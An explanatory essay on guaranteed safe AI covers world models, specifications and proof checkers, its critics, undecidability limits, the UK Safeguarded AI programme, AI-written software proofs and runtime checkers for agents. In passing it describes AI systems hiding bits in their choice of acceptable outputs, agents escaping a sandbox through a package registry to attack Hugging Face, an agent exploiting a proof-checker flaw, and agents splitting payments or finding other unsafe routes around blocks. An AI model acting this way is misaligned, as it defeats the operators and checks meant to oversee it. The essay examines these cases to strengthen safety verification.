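Besides the AI, such a system has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the world model describes. The certificate may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

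The main addition is the world model, which describes the consequences that follow from each output. A specification over inputs and outputs can require a lender's model to reject anyone with debts above 60,000, but a requirement that nobody gets hurt refers to consequences, so it needs a world model first.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

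| Component | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | none, or a trained black-box simulator | learned causal models that people test (2) or fully audit (3) | models proved to be sound simplifications of physics (4), or a specification that must hold in every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0 to 7) | human judges (1), or plain language that a black-box AI interprets (2) | handwritten rules for limited properties (3), or logic in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts (4) | handwritten rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people want in every context (7) |
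| Verifier (0 to 10) | tests, from improvised ones (1) to automated attacks that use the AI's internal states (5) | sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever (6), or with a known limit on what remains uncovered (8) | a sound limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero (9), or the same with a proof short enough to read (10) |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The levels rank safety, not feasibility, and nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. A system can combine a strong component with a weak one. In the runway proofs by Katz and colleagues, the verifier would probably rank at level 9, but the network that generated the camera images was a trained black box, which is level 1 for a world model.

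### A worked example: an island's power supply

Suppose an island has solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery that holds 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). The generator adds 25 MWh an hour when it runs, but takes an hour to start. Net demand, the islanders' use minus the panels' output, is between 0 and 20 MWh in any hour. Each hour, a large neural network uses weather forecasts and fuel prices to decide whether the generator should run in the next one. This saves a lot of fuel, but nobody can verify the network.

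The state consists of the battery's charge and whether the generator is running. The world model is one line of arithmetic:

new charge = old charge − net demand + 25 if the generator is running, up to a maximum of 100.

The specification requires a charge of at least 10 MWh at the end of every hour. The model doesn't predict demand or give it a probability, so the proof has to work for every value from 0 to 20.

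A proposal can meet the specification for the next hour and still be unsafe. If the charge is 35 and the generator is off, leaving it off for another hour keeps the charge at 15 or more. But the generator can't help in the hour after that, and the battery could run out. The checker therefore maintains a stronger condition: the charge must be at least 10 if the generator is running and at least 30 if it isn't. It accepts a proposal only if this condition will still hold after the worst possible hour.

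| Generator now | Proposal for the next hour | Lowest charge after this hour | Checker accepts if the charge now is |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | charge − 20 | at least 50 |
| off | on | charge − 20 | at least 30 |
| on | off | charge + 5 | at least 25 |
| on | on | charge + 5 | at least 10 |

If the charge is 45 and the generator is off, the network may propose leaving it off because the forecast is sunny. The checker subtracts 20, gets 25, rejects the proposal and starts the generator. It would have accepted the proposal at a charge of 60.

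The proof is a short induction. The island starts in a state where the condition holds. Whenever the condition holds, the checker can safely order the generator to run, so it always has an acceptable order to fall back on. Every order it accepts preserves the condition, and the condition implies a charge of at least 10. The specification therefore holds at the end of every hour, whatever the network proposes. The proof doesn't require inspecting the network's weights, and it would still hold if the islanders replaced the network with a trillion-parameter model.

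The guarantee still depends on several things that nobody has proved:

- Net demand never exceeds 20 MWh in an hour.
- The battery's meter is accurate.
- The generator has fuel and starts when told to.
- The network can't control the equipment except through the checker.

The model also tracks the charge only once an hour. If the generator is running with the charge at 10, and the islanders use 20 MWh in the first half-hour, the charge falls to 2.5 before it recovers.

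Caution uses extra fuel, since some of the rejected proposals would have turned out well. If the islanders could show that net demand never exceeds 12, the generator could stay off at a charge as low as 34, instead of 50. But the proof would then not cover an hour in which demand reached 13.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With hourly steps, a year has 8,760 steps. If ε is one in a million, the island is safe all year with a probability of at least 99.1%. If ε is one in ten thousand, that lower bound is about 42%. The formula is easy to prove, but ε has to come from data and engineering judgement.

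Real grids need many more variables, but the arrangement can be similar. The May 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's plan for a British research programme, describes systems made of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour.

### Checking a proof instead of verifying a network

The island's checker can do all the reasoning itself. For a harder problem, the AI would have to supply a proof along with its plan, and the checker would confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Finding the proof may take an enormous search, but checking it takes far less work. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. People then have to trust that short program, but they don't have to understand the AI, the plan or the proof.

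Under this approach, the operator keeps the best available network and loses performance only when the checker rejects a good proposal, so the case for verifiable models no longer depends on an interpretable model matching that network. Verification also no longer requires bounding every layer of a transformer. But the premise that the requirement can be stated becomes harder to satisfy, because the specification now has to cover the consequences of the AI's outputs, and someone has to build a world model that connects the two.

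Some systems still require verifying a network in this way. If a neural controller adjusts a machine thousands of times a second, there may be no time to check each action, so the proof has to cover the controller's response in every state. Ammann hopes to use neural certificates for this. The classic version is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number that falls as the system runs, much as a ball loses height while it settles in a bowl. A network can learn such a function where no person could write one. But a verifier still has to bound the controller's outputs over the whole range of states to confirm that the number always falls, and the limits on network size and input range described earlier still apply. A guarantee about the system therefore avoids those limits most fully when the AI produces a plan or program that a checker can examine before anyone uses it.

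### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who are also among Dalrymple's co-authors, had made a more ambitious proposal in 2023 in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human experts at any task). They wanted to build whole systems, down to the physical hardware, from components that provably comply with their specifications.

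Dalrymple and colleagues describe a foundation of simple sensors, memory devices and processors with proofs based on physics, including a guarantee that the devices reveal any failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these into larger systems whose proofs build on those of their parts. The approach starts with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. A component might erase its secret keys if someone tampers with it, and an AI chip might work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

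Tegmark and Omohundro would replace neural networks, at least in key modules, with ordinary verified software. An AI system would write this software, or researchers would extract it from a trained network, as MIPS extracts Python programs. Where extraction fails, as it does for nearly all of perception and language, the problem of finding an equally good verifiable substitute remains. Dalrymple and colleagues let the network stay opaque as long as a checker can approve its outputs. They also accept learned world models and probabilistic bounds, while Tegmark and Omohundro aim for models that are provably sound simplifications of the laws of physics.

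### Can anyone model the world accurately enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about it. At best, engineers might get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

One of Dickson's examples is the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only roughly a fifth of the risk.

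Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. The island's model includes very little about demand, but enough for the proof. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and usually much that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way. The model would include a range of things a person might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of them.

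This reply is logically sound, and it works for the island because the 20 MWh limit is believable and still leaves the network useful choices. Elsewhere it can be hard to find a limit that is both believable and useful. If other drivers may do anything physically possible, nobody can prove that a moving car will avoid a collision. If we assume that they keep to their lanes, the proof may succeed, but it doesn't cover drivers who leave their lanes, who cause many of the accidents.

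The sharpest disagreement is about machines that synthesise DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested requiring proofs that such machines can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state that we don't have. Scanning about a millionth of a human brain took years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and he thinks the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

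Defenders answer in two ways. One is to narrow the requirement. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anyone. If the pathogens are on a list, the problem is close to text matching, and a proof is realistic. But such a proof gives no protection against a new pathogen.

Their other answer is a conservative test for new viruses. A virus has to get into human cells to infect a person, so a checker could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the sequence unless it can rule out entry. The checker would have to analyse a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, as its defenders acknowledge. The larger difficulty is that it needs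 a proved limit on how proteins can interact, not just a prediction that is usually right. It also doesn't cover other ways DNA can do harm, such as directly altering a person's genes, which Dickson mentions. The test makes the problem much smaller than Dickson suggests, but its defenders accept that it is still beyond current capabilities.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects more generally that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This has some value on the island, where an inspector who sees the assumption "net demand never exceeds 20" knows which records to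 examine. A network that has passed a thousand simulated days doesn't come with a list of assumptions to check.

They also reply, less convincingly, that accurate world models must be possible if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity. But a harmful plan may need accurate predictions about only one course of events, while a safety proof has to account for every course of events the specification covers. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across its weights in a form that nobody can audit.

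Defenders also propose monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a backup if the data departs from the model. This helps only if the monitor can detect the departure before it does harm. If the island's charge is 30 and net demand reaches 24 with the generator off, the charge falls to 6. A monitor that compares the model with the data at the end of each hour detects the mistake only after the specification has failed.

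A proof may be correct but describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the synthesiser on the bench has exactly the circuits in the proof, or how someone using a chatbot over the internet could know which model is answering. Defenders propose cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. These can link a proof to a particular system, but the buyer then has to trust the hardware too.

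Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time. He accepts that it can help with proofs, but thinks it may not help with modelling and specification until AI systems are far more capable than human experts. Later progress supports his view on proofs. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. This is strong evidence that AI can do much of the search for proofs. It is weaker evidence about world models, because a mathematical problem comes with its definitions and has no starting conditions to measure.

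### Can anyone write the specification?

World models make some requirements easier to state. A carmaker can't define a pedestrian in pixels, but it can require the distance between the car and any pedestrian to stay above zero. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety for the whole system in this way. The perception problem then becomes part of the world model, which must include an assumption about how often, and in what conditions, the detector misses a pedestrian.

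They sketch eight applications, and the specifications vary greatly in precision. For translating a program from one language to another, the two programs must behave identically and the new one must not have certain kinds of security flaw. For a medical agent, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and offer effective treatment, an aim too vague for a verifier to check.

A precise specification can still be wrong. If the island's network could also disconnect customers, it could keep the battery above 10 MWh by cutting off the hospital. A rule that works as a rough measure of safety in ordinary conditions may fail once a capable system searches for the easiest way to satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law. They suggest using AI to look for cases in which two proposed specifications disagree, so that people can decide which one they meant. This should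 find some gaps, but it can't show that none remain.

The specification may also have to cover messages hidden in the AI's answers. If 1,024 schedules pass the checker, the choice among them can carry 10 bits to an accomplice. Defenders suggest accepting only solutions that are provably unique. The AI could then either give the solution or decline, which reveals at most one bit. But few practical problems have only one acceptable answer. When the battery is well charged, the island's checker accepts either order, so the network could send up to 24 bits a day.

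Defenders concede most on language. They don't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety seems intractable. They recommend it for fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and hope that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage. Some critics find this inconsistent, saying that advocates cite powerful general AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, but closed, well-understood problems to argue that they are feasible.

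The two positions are compatible only if people use a powerful AI solely for tasks with checkable answers and prevent it from acting or communicating in any other way. Much current use of frontier models, including conversation, advice and open-ended writing, does not meet these conditions.

### What undecidability rules out

Computability theory limits what any checker can do, however fast the computer. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper may approve a program only if it has a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

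No gatekeeper of this kind can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and, if it finishes, does something unsafe. That program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A gatekeeper that approved exactly the safe programs would therefore identify exactly the computations that never finish, which contradicts a result Turing proved in 1936.

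The program can be ordinary. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody had proved or refuted it when Pérez-Acle wrote. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true. Every test run so far has been harmless, but certifying the program would require proving the conjecture.

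Another program searches for a certificate from the gatekeeper of its own safety, opens the safe if it finds one, and otherwise does nothing. A gatekeeper that makes no mistakes can never certify this program, because the certificate would cause it to open the safe. Without a certificate the program does nothing, so it is safe even though the gatekeeper can't approve it. Pérez-Acle shows that such a program need be only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's rules.

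A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Any gatekeeper that finishes well before the limit will be wrong about some program of this kind, so one that is always right can't be much faster than a full trial run.

Kang and Kim prove that adding a clever AI doesn't remove the limit. One working attack proves that a program is unsafe, which logicians call a Σ₁ claim because it says that some case exists. Safety is a Π₁ claim, meaning that it must hold in every case, so a long series of failed attacks doesn't prove it. A better AI tries the most promising attacks first, but if it finds none that work, there may still be one that it hasn't reached.

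### What it leaves open

These theorems rule out any single procedure that classifies all programs correctly. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, and a designer can choose a program so that its safety can be proved. The usual method, as Kang and Kim describe it, is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step and rules out any violation. The island's condition on charge and generator is an invariant. A proof of a few lines covers infinitely many possible futures because it deals with a single step that applies to all of them.

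A gatekeeper can also reject whatever it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle shows that this works if there is a checkable set of programs that includes everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse. eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already takes this approach. Its verifier accepts programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

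Difficult programs seem to be rare unless someone searches for them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status was known, running each one for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But an AI trying to get a program past a gatekeeper won't choose at random, so it is still worth requiring a proof. For a designer who controls what the system accepts, undecidability mostly means rejecting some good proposals. The accuracy of the world model and the choice of specification are bigger problems.

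### Four conditions on a proof of safety

Kang and Kim give four conditions that a proof of safety depends on but can't itself establish.

| Condition | How it could fail on the island | Related example from Kang and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is sound | a bug makes the checker accept an order that it should reject | Lean, a widely used proof checker, had flaws that could let it accept false proofs, and an OpenAI agent exploited one |
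| The underlying theory is consistent | the rules of arithmetic contradict each other | no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency |
| The definitions capture what people mean | the battery stays charged while the hospital is dark | a proof in Lean may be correct but concern a different statement from the one the mathematician intended |
| The model matches the deployed system | the network controls the battery through a maintenance connection that the model leaves out | AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 |

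In the July incident, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were attempting hacking tasks in an isolated environment. They escaped through its package registry, a server for downloading software components, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand on the assumption that the registry only supplied packages, but the registry could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

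Engineers have to revisit some of these conditions more often than others. Thousands of proofs can share one verifier and one theory, and mathematicians have studied the common theories for a century. Kang and Kim think proofs can share definitions too, which is more plausible for standard mathematical objects than for the specification of one island's grid. Engineers have to check the match between model and system again for each deployment, and attackers will test it.

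### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA has committed £59 million to it, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and is due to end in late 2027.

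Ammann recalls that the first plan had two aims. One was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The other was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. One part of the programme would develop languages and software for models, specifications and proofs, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to physical systems.

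The plan has changed a great deal since then.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | a language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | larger and more ambitious, with the £18 million from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation | cancelled |
| Applications | £5.4 million for ten teams, then £8.4 million for a second phase | no second phase for physical systems, and a new focus on cybersecurity |

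The original figures for applications come from ARIA (2024), and those for machine learning from ARIA (2025).

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the first change. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. He also thought that ARIA would, more likely than not, have chosen none of the applicants for the main award. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software and critical infrastructure. ARIA also says its earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available has proved false. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems whose operators choose or are required to use it.

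Much of the funded work is theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects on the mathematics of models, specifications and certificates, many of them in category theory, which studies how structures fit together. The 22 include a project on certifying AI agents, led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford, and one on certificates for systems that involve chance, led by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham. A later version of the list marks at least seven of the 22 as closed.

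The application ARIA describes in most detail is medicine supply chains. The team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified where guarantees would be most useful. It is now working with companies to build and test products. A world model requires this preparation, but ARIA doesn't report that the project has deployed a system with a proved guarantee.

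The newer work is closer to conventional software verification. ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with AI-assisted, machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it. The funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still listed the winners of an earlier competition as to be announced, although that competition had closed. For a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control when they communicate over the internet.

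The move to software makes the world model much simpler. A firewall's world model has to describe the messages that can arrive, the machine that runs the program and what attackers can do, but not the weather or the islanders' habits. ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and cyberattacks are urgent, so the change isn't evidence that modelling physical systems had failed. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But the programme no longer has its second phase of physical applications, so it is less likely to settle the dispute with Dickson before it ends.

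## What have proofs around frontier models achieved so far?

So far, most proofs around frontier models have been about ordinary software, which needs only a simple world model. The main obstacle used to be the labour of writing the proofs, but AI systems took over most of it in 2026.

The new proofs cover the programs AI writes, the programs it runs on, and the rules that limit what an agent (an AI system that acts by calling software tools) may do. None of them covers the model's weights.

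### From a fuzz test to a proof

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each library comes with small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library's functions. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it checks only the inputs it tries, and the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

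Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 such libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, explains that the team converted the existing fuzz tests into specifications automatically, and Claude then had to prove them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs. Each has roughly this form:

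*For every input shorter than 64 MB: the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory a program is allowed to use, and attackers can often exploit one to take over a computer. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects to always be true.

The specification doesn't depend on what the library is for, so the same wording works for an image decoder and a URL parser. This also makes it a weak requirement, since a decoder could satisfy it even if it turned every picture upside down or ignored its input and exited immediately.

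Many of the libraries had bugs, and a program with a memory error can't be proved free of them. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. Claude also proved that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This is a stronger kind of statement, and its specification does describe what the program should do, because a committee had already written that down.

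### How far this is from the software people run

The proofs concern machine code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them. But they rely on mathematical models of Linux and of RISC-V, a chip design with a simple instruction set. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips, and with a different standard C library, glibc.

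Even a simple program calls strcmp, a function that compares two pieces of text, when it starts up. In the simpler C library on RISC-V, strcmp has 14 instructions and four jumps. The version that glibc selects for the processor in Leip's project has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

Leip's team proved that a security property holds for a program on x86 from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem assumes one specific processor, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the process. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. Each assumption is reasonable, but a correctly verified program could still go wrong on a computer where one of them doesn't hold.

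A proof about the test program also covers only the calls that program makes. A photo app calls the library's functions in its own order and with its own settings, so it may make calls that the proof doesn't cover.

### What took 20 person-years

The usual benchmark for software proofs is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs separate). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort of verifying it at about 20 person-years.

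| Project | Subject | Lines in the proof language | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2005 | a C compiler | 42,000 | compiled programs behave like their source code |
| seL4, 2009 | an operating-system kernel | 200,000 | the C code does only what its specification allows |
| Signal, 2026 | a test program for encrypted messaging | 6.5 million | messages stay secret and authentic |
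| OSS-Fuzz libraries, 2026 | 239 test programs | about 180 million | no crashes on inputs under 64 MB |

The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, the proofs about the OSS-Fuzz libraries would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because its proofs are probably wordier than an expert's, at around 33 lines per machine instruction, and because the seL4 theorem is much stronger. A kernel that never crashed but gave one program's memory to another would violate seL4's specification, and might well satisfy one that only forbids crashes.

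Even with that discount, the cost has fallen enormously. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains why this happened here first. Checking a proof takes little computation, so a language model can propose any number of bad proofs and waste only computing time. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, spent twelve years on formal methods, then moved to fuzzing because proofs wouldn't scale. With AI help, Donaldson proved a sizeable theorem in Lean without having used that proof checker before.

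Updating a proof used to be nearly as discouraging as writing it. The seL4 developers needed about a person-year to repair their proofs after adding one feature to the kernel. Donaldson reports that language models are good at such repairs and at the tedious work of connecting a verification tool to a real programming language with all its oddities.

Donaldson is less hopeful about fully automatic tools that explore every state a system can reach. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states, and even a clever language model can't reduce that number. He suspects that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving an NP-hard puzzle. If so, the progress may not carry over to neural networks. A proof about a decompression routine can follow the designer's reasons for expecting it to work, but nobody designed the weights of a trained network, and verifiers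 for networks still mostly have to split cases.

### Signal's messages

The strongest result so far concerns the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the ARM machine code for libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. These properties include forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secret again after such a theft.

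These requirements are much closer to what users want than "the program doesn't crash". Cryptographers spent decades turning "nobody else can read my messages" into mathematics, and the project could draw on their definitions. One agent wrote the specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean confirmed it against the approved specification. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which cover the specifications and the model of the processor. Reviewers don't have to read the proofs themselves, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read.

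*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. The researchers also ran the system on old versions of Signal with known flaws, and it identified the flaws and showed that the proof could not be completed. This is evidence that the specification is not so weak that everything passes.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. Proofs about the protocol also can't protect a user who leaves their phone unlocked where someone else can reach it.

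### Bugs that survive a proof

A proof checker can't detect when a theorem is the wrong one to prove. Donaldson therefore wants people to review and test specifications more carefully now that AI writes the proofs.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption algorithms and a chat client. The agent wrote in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand. The verified software still contained multiple critical defects.

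Another case is lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Testers later ran it more than a hundred million times and found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it. One let an attacker stall the program, a failure that none of the specifications covered. The other was an overflow in the runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs depend on without verifying.

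AI can also find bugs by formalising code without verifying the finished product. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case involving the software around a frontier model. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, asked Claude to formalise the toolkit that developers use to build agents on Claude. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, since the AI also chose what to model and what to assume. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but isn't reassured to hear that someone has formally verified a system, because people use "formally verified" to mean so many different things.

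For software, verification looks far more practical than it did in 2024, and the case for verifiable models now depends mostly on whether we can state what the software is required to do.

### The programs that serve a model

Keystone, a project that Donaldson and collaborators have begun with money from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, will try to verify software closer to the model itself. Its target is inference software, which runs a language model for many users at once. A fault in this software could expose one customer's conversation to another or let an attacker take the service down.

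This software has an unusually clean specification. A transformer is a mathematical function from its weights and the preceding tokens to the next token, and the software should compute that function. The code is complicated because it includes many shortcuts that save time, such as storing the intermediate results for an opening that many prompts share and processing requests from different users together. The proof would have to show that none of these shortcuts changes the answer.

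If Keystone succeeds, a user will know that the answer came from the stated weights and nothing else. The proof would hold equally well for weights that give dangerous answers. But it would help with the complaint that people using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is replying.

### A payment rule that a checker can enforce

Rules for agents come closer to what people fear from AI. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices, with one restriction: no payment above €1,000 without a manager's approval. In temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, the restriction reads

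G( pay(*i*, *a*) and *a* > 1,000 → O approved(*i*, *a*) ).

G means "at every step" and O means "at some earlier step". The formula means that whenever the agent pays an amount *a* above €1,000 on invoice *i*, a manager has already approved that amount for that invoice. The company puts a small checker between the agent and the bank.

| Step | Event | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent tries to pay €400 on invoice 17 | allows it |
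| 2 | agent tries to pay €2,500 on invoice 18 | blocks it |
| 3 | manager approves €2,500 on invoice 18 | records the approval |
| 4 | agent tries to pay €2,500 on invoice 18 | allows it |
| 5 | agent tries to pay €2,500 on invoice 18 again | allows it |

The proof is short. Every payment passes through the checker, which blocks any that would violate the formula, so no sequence of actions can violate it, whichever model runs the agent.

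Step 5 is still a mistake. The formula requires only an earlier approval, so a single approval covers any number of identical payments. The agent could also have avoided needing the manager's approval by splitting the bill into payments of €1,000, €1,000 and €500. An accountant can fix both faults by making each approval valid for only one payment and applying the limit to the total paid on an invoice. The repaired rule is just as easy to prove. It still depends on the approvals coming from the manager's own account and the agent having no other way to spend money.

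### A rule that nobody can write

Suppose an airline uses an agent to answer customers and requires that it never mislead them. A customer with a non-refundable ticket asks about a refund, and the agent replies that refunds arrive within seven days. The reply is true, and a checker that compared it with the airline's records would accept it, but the customer will reasonably conclude that they are getting a refund.

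The same sentence would be a good answer to a customer with a refundable ticket. Whether it misleads depends on what the reader already believes and will infer, and the airline's system records neither. The formula for payments worked because "pay", "approved" and the amount all correspond to events that the software can detect.

The airline can prove narrower things, such as that every price in a message matches the database, or that every message about refunds includes the conditions of that customer's ticket. These rules are worth having and would have prevented the mistake above, but an agent could obey both and still talk someone into insurance they don't need.

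### Translating rules, and checking plans

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies that try to verify or restrict what language-model agents do. It treats a plan as a finite sequence of actions, such as tool calls, and safety as a formula the sequence must satisfy. Temporal logic can express that a user must log in before the agent opens their data. Another language, PDDL, describes each action by the conditions it needs and the effects it has. A program called a model checker can then search the states a plan might lead to. The check can happen before the plan starts, before each action, or afterwards in the logs.

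People mostly write their rules in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into a formal one. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into PDDL with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. The wrong translations are dangerous because most of them are grammatically valid and look fine. A model might turn the payment rule into "every approved payment is above €1,000", and the checker would enforce it. Current models probably do better, since the review goes back to work from 2022. But even a perfect benchmark record wouldn't show that a particular formula means what the manager meant, so somebody has to read the formula or try it on cases like the five steps above.

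### Why blocking bad actions isn't enough

Checking each action just before it happens is the most mature method in the review. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by about 65%, but the guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan.

Whether the agent gets its job done safely is a separate matter. Dantas and colleagues measure this by the safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly and without breaking a rule ÷ all tasks.

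In a study of agents that handle transactions for customers, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings tested, the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. The review calls this loss the verifier tax.

Repeated attempts are part of the explanation. If each unsafe attempt has a 94% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, an agent that makes ten attempts during a task has a 54% chance of finishing it without a violation. With twenty attempts, the chance is 29%. An agent that responds to a block by trying something similar makes more attempts, which lowers the chance further.

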